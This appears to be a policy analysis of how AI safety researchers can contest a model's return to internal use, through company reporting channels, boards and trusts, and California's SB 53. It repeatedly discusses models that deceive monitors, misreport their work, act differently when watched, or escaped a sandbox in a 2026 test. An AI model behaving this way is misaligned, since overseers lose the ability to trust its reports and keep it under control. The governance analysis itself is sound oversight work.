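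That is reasonable advice in a company where experts disagree every day. The review is well suited to a different kind of mistake, where leaders make a decision without knowing important facts. For example, before OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, a member of the team that had seen the agents' message board could have told Compliance that the leaders in charge lacked important information, provided she knew about the restart. Compliance would then have had two days at most to act.

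In version one, the missing test could count at OpenAI as either a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern. Its examples of misconduct include breaches of AI safety law, but violations of its own AI safety policies only if they are intentional. A deliberately skipped test would therefore seem to merit an investigation, while a forgotten one gets the informal review. The researcher may not know whether the test was skipped deliberately. OpenAI also promised in the Preparedness Framework to investigate noncompliance, and it is unclear whether the informal review is meant to satisfy that promise. She should probably report the missing test as possible misconduct and let the company decide how to classify it, since OpenAI invites reports from people who are unsure.

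OpenAI's protection from retaliation covers both versions. An employee acts in good faith if she reasonably believes that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed", so on paper the company may not punish her for a risk objection. OpenAI counts subtle treatment, such as isolating someone, as retaliation, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so an employee and the company could easily dispute whether a bad review after a report is retaliation. OpenAI also protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct, but not those who refuse work they merely consider too dangerous.

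OpenAI's policy has improved a good deal. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the earlier version for lacking detail and for running reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. In the new version, the Compliance team has the central role. AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told the group that it had begun the revision before receiving them, so AIWI may deserve only some of the credit.

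Several of the remaining gaps would especially hurt a researcher who has been overruled. AIWI found no way for her to appeal the outcome or to go directly to the Safety and Security Committee through this process. If Compliance decides that the committee does not need to hear about the model, the policy gives her no way to try again. AIWI also could not establish how independent the Compliance team is of the executives. It assessed the written policy, and OpenAI's practice may be better or worse than the policy requires.

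### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Less is public about the other large developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scores companies' policies from 0 to 10 on many separate points. The three highest-scoring companies all do well, on average, on what an employee may report and badly on what happens after a report.

| Company | Overall | Provisions specific to AI safety | Investigation process |
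|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.9 | 9 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 7 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 9 | 1 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 0 | 1 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores date from before Anthropic published its noncompliance policy and OpenAI revised its own, so both companies would probably score higher today. The table is a better guide to the other three.

Google publishes a code of conduct but keeps several more detailed policies internal, so the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded Google DeepMind as having no public-facing whistleblowing policy. In its survey answers, the company said it accepts reports of safety concerns even when no rule has been broken, promises to acknowledge a report within 7 days and reach an outcome within 90, and allows employees to go to regulators if it misses a deadline. The Future of Life Institute still gave Google 0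 for acknowledging reports and 2 out of 10 for timely feedback, presumably because it could not find those promises in the documents it had. If the survey answers are accurate, a researcher at Google DeepMind would have better terms in version two than at Anthropic or OpenAI, but she would need to read the internal policies to be sure.

xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy covers violations of law. It did not tick the boxes for breaches of its own safety framework or for concerns that break no rule. A skipped test would count only if a law had required it, and the researcher in version two would have no channel at all. Meta scored well for making its policy accessible but received zero on every point specific to AI safety. Someone there could still try the general channel for breaches of the code of conduct.

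None of the three appears to have published a procedure for recording disagreement with a release decision. OpenAI's Compliance team tracks each concern it receives, but nobody has to attach its record of a concern to the decision or show it to whoever approves the model's next release.

### How often anyone uses these channels

No AI company seems to publish regular figures on how many reports it receives or upholds. The Future of Life Institute gave all eight companies it examined zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work and zero for letting people appeal. Anthropic once informally shared some information about use of its channel during a review of the RSP with METR, and AIWI urged it to share such information regularly. Anthropic found the lapses it disclosed in 2024 through its own review and did not attribute any of them to an employee's report.

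It is impossible to say whether the channels work without figures. A company that received no reports in a year might have broken no rules, or its staff might not trust the hotline. The share of reports made anonymously and the number of people who suffered retaliation after reporting would help distinguish the two. The most useful figures for judging whether staff can contest a model's return to service would be how many reports changed a decision and how long that took. No public case shows an employee stopping or reversing a model's return through such a report.

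Anthropic has promised more checking than its rivals have. About once a year, it will commission an outside review of whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. The reviewers could find a duty that everyone inside had overlooked, but because they would check only procedure, they would not assess whether the researcher in version two was right.

Evidence from other industries gives some reason for caution about reporting internally. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported inside their company. However, 75% of the people whose cases succeeded had also reported internally first. If most employees start with an internal report, most victims of retaliation will have done so too. People who keep a complaint inside the company can still face retaliation,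 but these figures do not measure how much risk an internal report adds.

AIWI advises staff to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern, even internally. A lawyer can check which protections apply and help the employee document the problem without breaking her confidentiality agreement. Finding a lawyer and explaining the case may take longer than the company needs to switch the model back on, so it makes sense for safety staff to get this advice before there is a particular decision to contest.

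## Can safety staff take an objection to the board?

An employee who can't resolve an objection with executives or the compliance team may want to take it to the board of directors, which hires the chief executive and can overrule their decisions. How much this helps depends on whether she can speak to a director herself, whether executives must tell the directors about the dispute, and whether the directors can stop a model. Anthropic promises to tell its board about noncompliance reports, but has published no general rule that lets the board block a model's return to service. OpenAI has a board committee with explicit authority to halt a release, but staff have no published way to bring it a dispute.

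### What Anthropic's directors hear

Anthropic promises in the RSP to update its board every quarter on reports of possible noncompliance, whether or not the investigation upheld them. California's SB 53 separately requires large developers to brief directors quarterly on some staff reports. Anthropic's inclusion of rejected reports helps the researcher in the example, because the RSO may have approved the model's return and then rejected her complaint about it, and a director could ask him why. But the RSP does not specify how much detail the update must contain, and a director who learns only that the company received four reports and upheld one would have little basis for questioning the RSO's decision.

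If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public. However, the company itself decides whether a report meets both conditions. The lapses it disclosed in 2024 would presumably not have met the second condition, since it judged that they posed minimal risk. In version one, the RSO could agree that the company skipped a required test, order the test, and treat the matter as minor. The directors might then read about it nearly three months later, after engineers had been using the model the whole time.

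Directors also receive each Risk Report with the staff's comments. Under the 2024 rules, they were informed before a model's deployment. Now executives inform them promptly after approving the report, and usually do not need the board's approval. A director who disagrees with an ordinary decision would therefore be trying to reverse one that executives had already made.

### Whether staff can write to a director

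In 2024 an Anthropic employee publicly described how to report a suspected breach of the RSP. The reporting page sent reports by default to the RSO, who was then Sam McCandlish. Anyone who was worried about the RSO, or did not trust him to handle the matter, could go to the board instead. The board's contact for these reports was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that it would be awkward to take a concern about the chief executive to her. The employee agreed and offered to suggest adding another director.

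The current RSP guarantees less than that account described. It guarantees a recipient on the board only when a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, and distrust of his judgement does not qualify. The internal reporting page may offer more than this minimum.

The director who receives the report could still be Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, names her as chair of the board. As president, she already received reports about the RSO in December 2025, so Anthropic could have met the new requirement that a board member receive the report without changing the recipient. Sending the report to a director from outside the company would make a great difference to the researcher, who has already lost an argument with the executives.

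Safety staff could take an objection to individual directors. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, also names Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, as the lead independent director. The RSP doesn't forbid an employee to email any of them, but they are not obliged to reply, and a director who is unsure what to make of a technical complaint may forward it to management.

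An email of this kind might not count as a noncompliance report either, so the RSP's promise to protect people who report noncompliance from retaliation might not cover it. In version one, the researcher would do better to file the formal report first and then tell a director about it. This would give her a stronger claim to protection and give the director something specific to ask about. In version two, she has no formal report to file, so she would rely on Anthropic's unpublished policies for protection and on the director's interest for a response.

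### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose most of its directors. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees own no shares and are paid only for their time. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, Anthropic said when Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, joined.

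The Trust's power comes from a special class of shares, which originally let it elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It can now elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the stock market filing described in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If they thought a model's return was reckless, they could urge the directors to act and eventually replace the directors they had elected.

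The trustees have a few other ways to influence a decision. Anthropic must brief them regularly on model training, test results and safeguards. Since April 2026 they have also been able to require an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and they must approve the reviewers. A review could help the researcher in version two, because outside experts could judge whether the clean test results show that the model has changed. Anthropic says it will choose reviewers who understand how models can mislead evaluations. But the reviewers have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic's executives can go ahead in the meantime.

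Anthropic must also warn the Trust before it takes certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably to somebody outside the company. Letting Anthropic's own engineers use a model again does not look like such a transfer. The agreement that governs the Trust was still unpublished in October 2026, so outsiders could not check whether it contained anything more useful to an objector.

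Anthropic has published no procedure for staff to contact the trustees. An employee's comments on a draft Risk Report would reach them, but one comment among many is easy to miss. She could write to a trustee directly, but that is riskier than writing to a director because the trustees are not part of the company, and she would want legal advice before sending anything confidential. The trustees could easily fix this by publishing an address and saying how they would handle staff messages.

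It is also unclear whether the trustees could settle a technical argument. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that four of the five seats were filled in October 2026, by Bernanke, the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems a fair description of its membership. The trustees don't need to understand retraining if they are willing to order a review by people who do, but someone has to tell them about the issue first.

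### Would the directors stop a model?

Like any company board, Anthropic's can question executives, give them instructions and dismiss the chief executive. But under the RSP, the chief executive and the RSO decide on deployment, and the stock market filing is unclear about when the board must step in. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who would have the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

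The votes may also be closer than the Trust's majority suggests. Early in October 2026, the Trust controlled four of the seven seats, but one of the four was vacant. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and an investors' representative. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have decided the matter if the Trust's three directors had wanted to stop a model and the other three had not. Anthropic may have changed this rule for the listing, but filling the vacant seat would have prevented such a tie.

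Directors whom the Trust elects also have duties to shareholders. In 2024 Anthropic's general counsel cited these duties to explain why its board probably could not do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board had done in 2023. A critic replied that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, so the board could lawfully dismiss the chief executive for the public's sake if it had properly considered the shareholders. The critic has the better argument in the example, because keeping one model switched off for longer would cost shareholders far less than losing a chief executive.

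### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. The Trust still chooses four of the seven directors. The founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder questions, including the election of the other three directors. Public shareholders generally cannot change the result of a vote, so an objector gains little by persuading them.

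Employees other than the founders receive a class of shares that has no financial value but lets them vote on a limited list of matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, employees could help remove a check on the founders, or preserve it by refusing to vote with them. Neither use of the shares would let an employee put a model's return to service to a vote.

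The listing does not appear to have changed the RSP's rules on who receives reports and what the board hears, but it made one existing arrangement more conspicuous. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from the requirement to have an independent committee nominate directors, and Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She therefore has a formal role in recruiting the people who would hear a complaint about management, although the Trust still makes the final decision on its own four seats.

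### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI has two safety bodies with similar names but very different powers. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, only advises the chief executive, so he can reject an employee's objection even if she persuades the group. The Safety and Security Committee consists of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and can overrule him if she persuades it.

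Under an October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, the committee may require changes to safety procedures, up to and including halting a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. It can therefore uphold a risk objection, such as the one from the researcher in version two, without finding that anyone broke a rule.

The committee's power over internal use is less certain. The memorandum mentions halting a "release", a word most people would not use for giving a model back to the company's own engineers. The power to require changes to safety procedures seems broad enough to cover internal use, since the committee could demand another test before it resumed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows the board to reverse a decision made under it. An executive who wanted to resist could still argue that routine internal use was an operational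 matter, and settling that argument might take longer than making the decision.

The Preparedness Framework lets the committee see the company's safety processes and demand reports from executives. It does not clearly require executives to tell the committee each time the chief executive rejects the advisory group's advice, and it gives staff no way to bring the committee a dispute. Under the Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI's Compliance team may pass a safety concern to the committee, but the employee cannot insist on it. The committee has the power the researcher needs, but she depends on someone else to ask the committee to use it.

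OpenAI has tried to make the committee independent of the business, and its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, but many of its own directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it would be hard for directors who serve on both boards not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's Trust, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board without a vote. A researcher worried about hidden deception could expect Christiano to understand her argument quickly, but she would have to write to him on her own initiative because there is no procedure for doing so.

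### What OpenAI's directors were not told before November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The directors' complaints included several about safety reviews. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases in advance. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before the joint board had reviewed it. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4 but later confirmed it.

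According to Keach Hagey, a journalist who wrote a book about Altman, OpenAI's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about the test. Neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it during the meeting. This is probably the closest known case to what the researcher in version one would attempt, because an employee knew that somebody had skipped a required safety review and told a director in person. The directors learned of the breach only after the test had happened, and they did not prevent the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023.

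Hagey also reported that Altman told the board of directors that the joint safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. In a 2024 interview, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it almost impossible for them to know how well those processes worked.

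Much of the other evidence against Altman came from the company's leadership. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was also a director, and he sent the independent directors a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He testified in 2025 that many of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the second-hand claims. An ordinary researcher would not have had his board seat or his access to other executives.

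After the board removed Altman in 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. An employee who takes an objection to directors may find that colleagues side with the chief executive, as OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly did.

OpenAI has replied that the crisis was not about safety. An independent review commissioned by the company found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to Altman's dismissal. After Toner's interview, the new board's chair, Bret Taylor, pointed to that finding and to the number of employees who had wanted Altman back. The finding is compatible with most of what Toner said. Directors who learn by accident that someone skipped a safety review may lose trust in the chief executive without thinking that the model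 was dangerous.

Former directors later testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had misled them (Fortune, 2026). The jury ruled against Musk in May 2026, but his case concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict is little evidence of whether Altman had kept the board properly informed.

### What a board can do when management controls its information

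A board that depends on executives for its information can still check a specific claim, as Toner did by asking for the approvals. Directors have a much harder time discovering a problem nobody has mentioned, because they don't know what to ask for. In the India case, they learned what to ask from the employee in the hallway. A direct line from staff to directors would therefore probably help safety employees more than another formal power for the board.

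More information would not help directors much if their only effective response was to dismiss the chief executive, which any director would hesitate to do over a single model after 2023. The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release is much easier to use because it doesn't require dismissing anyone. Anthropic could give its safety and risk committee a similar power to suspend a model's return, perhaps for two weeks, while the committee investigates. Executives would object that employees could use the committee to delay any decision they disliked, so it would need to be able to dismiss weak complaints quickly.

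Giving independent guardians too much power can also be risky. Jesse Fried, a law professor who doubts that OpenAI's restructuring solved its underlying problem, also worries about what a paper discussed by Fortune calls the "Ben & Jerry's risk", the danger that people appointed to protect a company's mission will harm its investors and ultimately the mission too. The events of 2023 give that worry some support, since most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats and he was soon chief executive again. Temporarily halting one model carries less of this risk than a fight over who runs the company.

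In version one, the researcher should keep her message to a director short and easy to check. She could name the test, cite the rule that requires it, and ask the director to request the dated results. If there are none, the executives have to explain why, and the director does not need to decide whether the model is deceptive. At Anthropic, she can also file a formal report that names the RSO as one of the people who approved the return, which should send the report to a board member. At OpenAI, she can ask the Compliance team to refer the breach to the Safety and Security Committee, and write to a committee member herself if the team refuses.

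In version two, if she asked for the test results, she would only get the clean results she already distrusts. The executives would show them to the board and describe her as a capable colleague who lost an argument. She needs to ask for something that could settle the question, such as an evaluation by outside experts who can examine the model's reasoning, with the model restricted until they finish. OpenAI's committee could order this, and Anthropic's directors could instruct management to arrange it. Even a sympathetic director would probably want to hear from the executives first, and the engineers would keep using the model in the meantime unless someone agreed to pause it.

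## What does California's SB 53 protect?

If executives and directors have both let a decision stand, a safety researcher can take her objection to the government. In California, the main law written for people in her position is SB 53, which forbids AI developers from punishing staff for certain reports or using contracts to prevent those reports. It protects any employee who reports a violation of law, but only some safety staff who report a danger that involves no violation. Neither kind of report obliges the company to switch the model off.

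Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law puts developers' duties in the Business and Professions Code and employee protections in the Labor Code, according to *California SB 53* (2025), the copy in AGORA's database of AI legislation. The employee protections add to section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's older whistleblower law for every industry.

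### Which developers it covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law bars all frontier developers from retaliating against protected employees, but only large ones must publish a safety framework, follow it, and give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel.

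In January 2026, the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. That list is probably out of date, since several companies have released much more powerful models during 2026. Companies do not always publish how much computing they use, so an employee may know better than any outsider whether her employer has passed the law's computing threshold.

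### Reports of a violation and reports of a danger

Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. It has long applied to everyone from engineers to office staff, but before SB 53 an AI company that ignored its own safety framework usually broke no law. Now a large developer must follow the framework it publishes under SB 53 and report certain incidents. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Section 1102.5 therefore protects employees who report suspected breaches of these duties.

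SB 53 added protection for reports of danger when the company has broken no law, but only if a covered employee makes the report.

| | Report of a violation | Report of a danger without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any employee | Covered employees only |
| What she must have reasonable cause to believe | The information shows a violation of law, such as a failure to follow the published framework | The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk |
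| Recipients in government | Any government or law enforcement agency | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
| Recipients inside the company | Someone with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The same, but the colleague must also be a covered employee |

Both lists include people with authority over the employee, so the researcher's first argument with the executives may already have been a protected disclosure. She does not have to go outside the company to be protected, but she needs reasonable cause for what she tells the executives. An email or a dated note of the meeting would help her prove what she said.

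A director probably also counts as someone with authority over her, although this list does not mention directors. A trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a more doubtful case, and a journalist is on neither list. LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. It also warns that the law does not define "federal authority", so the term may exclude members of Congress.

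The Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives companies' incident reports, is not on the list of recipients for protected reports of danger. An employee could still report a violation to it under section 1102.5, because it is a government agency. The law also requires the office to accept incident reports from the public, but an employee who filed one would need to allege a violation to be sure of protection.

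### Who counts as a covered employee

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The researcher in the example tests models for deception and studies how they fail, so she should qualify on almost any reading, but it is much less clear who else does.

The definition of a covered employee could be quite broad. For the purposes of the Labor Code, critical safety incidents include unauthorized access to model weights, even if it causes only a loss of property. LawAI points out that anyone working on information security is in some sense responsible for that risk. On a narrower reading, the definition covers only the safety team, or only those members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are likely to qualify, but that a court may have to decide.

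Limiting this protection to people who assess these risks for a living makes some sense, because their reports are likely to be better informed. But they are not always the first to see a problem. An engineer who uses the model to write code might catch it lying about its work. She can report a violation like anyone else, but she may have no protection for reporting a danger. Her best option may be to tell a colleague on the safety team, who can then make the report.

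Developers must notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending a written notice each year that the employee acknowledges. An acknowledged individual notice is useful evidence that the company considers the employee covered. A posted notice is much weaker evidence because everyone in the workplace can see it.

Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects contractors, whom AI companies often use for safety work, including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is an employee, but few people would want to rely on that argument when deciding whether to report.

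Outside evaluators have no protection either, whether they report a danger or help a government investigation. The METR and Redwood Research staff who examined OpenAI's agents in 2026 would have had none. OpenAI could not dismiss them because it was not their employer, but a developer that disliked an evaluator's report could stop inviting that evaluator. California's law also covers only people whose employment contracts fall under it, which probably excludes most staff in places such as London.

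### What the law treats as catastrophic

SB 53 protects a researcher's report of danger only if the report connects the model to a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Loss of share value does not count as property damage.

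The harm must also result from the model doing one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user. The law excludes risks from information already publicly available in similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

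These limits leave out some serious dangers. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not meet the threshold, nor would a risk of hundreds of deaths spread across separate incidents. A cyberattack of any size does not count under the autonomous-conduct category if a person directed the model to carry it out. Whistleblower laws in some other states have much lower thresholds.

A critical safety incident is an event that a frontier developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. For the purposes of this duty, the law lists four kinds of incident:

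- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

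Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed, and it nearly describes the example. The researcher's model used deception to get around monitoring while engineers were using it, not in a test designed to elicit this. The dispute would be about catastrophic risk. The company could say that misreporting some coding work is far from a disaster that kills 50 people. The researcher could reply that a model able to get around its developer's monitoring has shown that it might evade control, one of the routes to catastrophe the law recognises.

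She would still have to explain how evading control could lead to harm on that scale. A model that falsely claims to have run its tests probably doesn't meet the definition. One that repeatedly disabled a monitor while it had access to critical systems would come much closer to meeting it.

If the original deception did qualify and the company failed to report it within 15 days, the company broke the law, and any employee may report that. This holds in both versions of the example, so a researcher who thinks she has only a risk objection should check whether the company reported the incident that led to the withdrawal. Reporting the violation would do little about the model itself, because SB 53 does not make a model's return depend on an incident report or on the state's reply to one. The company could file late, perhaps pay a penalty, and keep using the model.

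The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 showed how much can fall outside the reporting duty. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack, because nobody was killed or injured, the harm was not catastrophic, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That conclusion may be right, but the last reason is doubtful, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. A stronger reason is that the agents may not have used deception against OpenAI in the sense the law requires, or the episode may not have shown a large enough increase in catastrophic risk.

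### Version one and the question of which framework binds

In version one, the company skipped a test that its safety framework required. That violates SB 53 only if the test was in the framework the company publishes to comply with the law, which may not be its best-known safety document. OpenAI's framework for this purpose is the Frontier Governance Framework, not the better-known Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI要監控訓練AI，法案補什麼* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news article about the law, mentions that Anthropic has published a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its voluntary RSP.

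An Anthropic employee could therefore have a valid noncompliance report under the RSP but no violation to report to the state. A lawyer might argue that the RSP also binds Anthropic, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Anthropic could answer that it had chosen a different document as its framework. Even if a court agreed with Anthropic, the employee might still be protected, since she needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation. But it would be safer to first look up the test in the compliance framework, which large developers must publish conspicuously on their websites.

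A company's framework may not name a deception test. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. But according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk.

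A company's public statements may also violate SB 53. Suppose the company says publicly that it completed every safety test before bringing the model back. If that claim is materially false and concerns how the company manages catastrophic risk, it can violate the law even if the skipped test appears only in a voluntary policy. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake by the communications team might not count.

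SB 53 also imposes more duties when a model returns to customers than when it returns to internal use. A large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk before or when it makes a substantially modified model available to outsiders. Retraining a model to remove deception could well be a substantial modification, although the company's own framework describes how it decides this. Letting its own engineers use the model is not "deployment" under SB 53, so the company does not have to publish a report. It only has to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

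The company can also change the rule. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. It could drop the test and bring the model back, and the public might not find out for a month. An employee who knows about the change can report it if the company misses the deadline.

### Version two and the anonymous channel

In version two, the company ran every required test, but the researcher thinks the model is still deceptive. If the company also met its other legal duties, her protection depends on her being a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that using the model poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. She does not have to prove that she is right, and her belief can be reasonable even if the company's experts disagree.

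A general suspicion that retraining hides bad behaviour probably isn't specific enough. She would need to explain what this model could do if she is right, including which systems it can reach, which safeguards it could weaken and how this might cause harm on the scale the law requires. That is easier to explain if the model maintains the company's security software or helps to train its successors than if it builds internal websites. She should also explain why the clean test results don't settle the question, since the Attorney General's lawyers will probably ask the company for those results.

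SB 53 also gives her a route inside the company that Anthropic's noncompliance policy does not. A large developer must give covered employees a reasonable process for anonymously reporting a violation of SB 53's rules for developers or a danger from catastrophic risk. The company must update her every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors.

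SB 53 requires the company to share the disclosures themselves with its directors, so a researcher's objection about risk could reach them without her emailing one directly. The RSP's quarterly updates to Anthropic's board need not include these disclosures. If the researcher accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share her report with that person, though the law does not forbid sharing it.

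The standard for using this channel is lower than the standard for protection from punishment. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith, meaning honestly, that there is a danger or a violation. To bring a retaliation claim under SB 53, she must have had reasonable cause for that belief, meaning evidence that would persuade a reasonable person in her position. LawAI points out that an employee could use the channel as intended, lose her anonymity, be punished, and have no claim under SB 53.

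If the researcher distrusts the retraining mainly because the model's answers now seem too polished, she can honestly report that concern. But if the company identifies and dismisses her, a court may find that her impression was not reasonable cause. Her case would be much stronger if she could point to examples of the model behaving differently when it seemed to know it was being watched. Writing down the evidence before using the channel is therefore worthwhile, even if the form doesn't ask for it.

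An employee who reports anonymously may not stay anonymous for long. LawAI thinks companies will often be able to identify a report's author, particularly if they let only covered employees use the reporting channel, and the law does not explicitly forbid companies from trying. The law also does not define what makes a reporting process "reasonable". LawAI warns that staff might stay silent if the company's own lawyers or an executive who could be the subject of a complaint ran the channel.

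### What an employee can win if the company retaliates

The law firm Steptoe reads SB 53 as giving whistleblowers who suffer retaliation a right to sue. The employee must first show that her protected report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate and independent reasons. This demanding standard would help a researcher whose manager first criticizes her performance a week after she writes to the Attorney General.

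She can also ask a court for a temporary order, which might keep her in her job or restore her to it while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the whistleblower provisions. When deciding whether an order is just, it must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal, but the company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees.

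Getting her job back could also matter for the model, because a researcher with access to test results can keep gathering evidence and raising the issue. But the order would address only the retaliation, and a judge could find that the company had punished her illegally without deciding whether she was right about the deception.

LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation under section 1102.5, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that could count as a large developer. The same developer faces up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its framework, failing to report an incident or making a prohibited false statement. Only the Attorney General can sue for these larger penalties, which do not apply to retaliation. A company is more likely to worry about a lawsuit from the employee, which could bring damages, legal costs and months of awkward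 questions about the model.

### The arguments over the law

Overall, LawAI judges that SB 53 greatly improves AI safety law in California but only partly succeeds in protecting whistleblowers. Its most useful criticism for the example is that the law does not clearly protect someone who warns that a critical safety incident is likely. To be protected, such a warning has to meet the test for a violation or for catastrophic danger. A researcher who sees signs that a model is learning to deceive its monitors may therefore have to wait until the problem is much more serious, even though the main value of her warning would have been to prevent it from getting that far.

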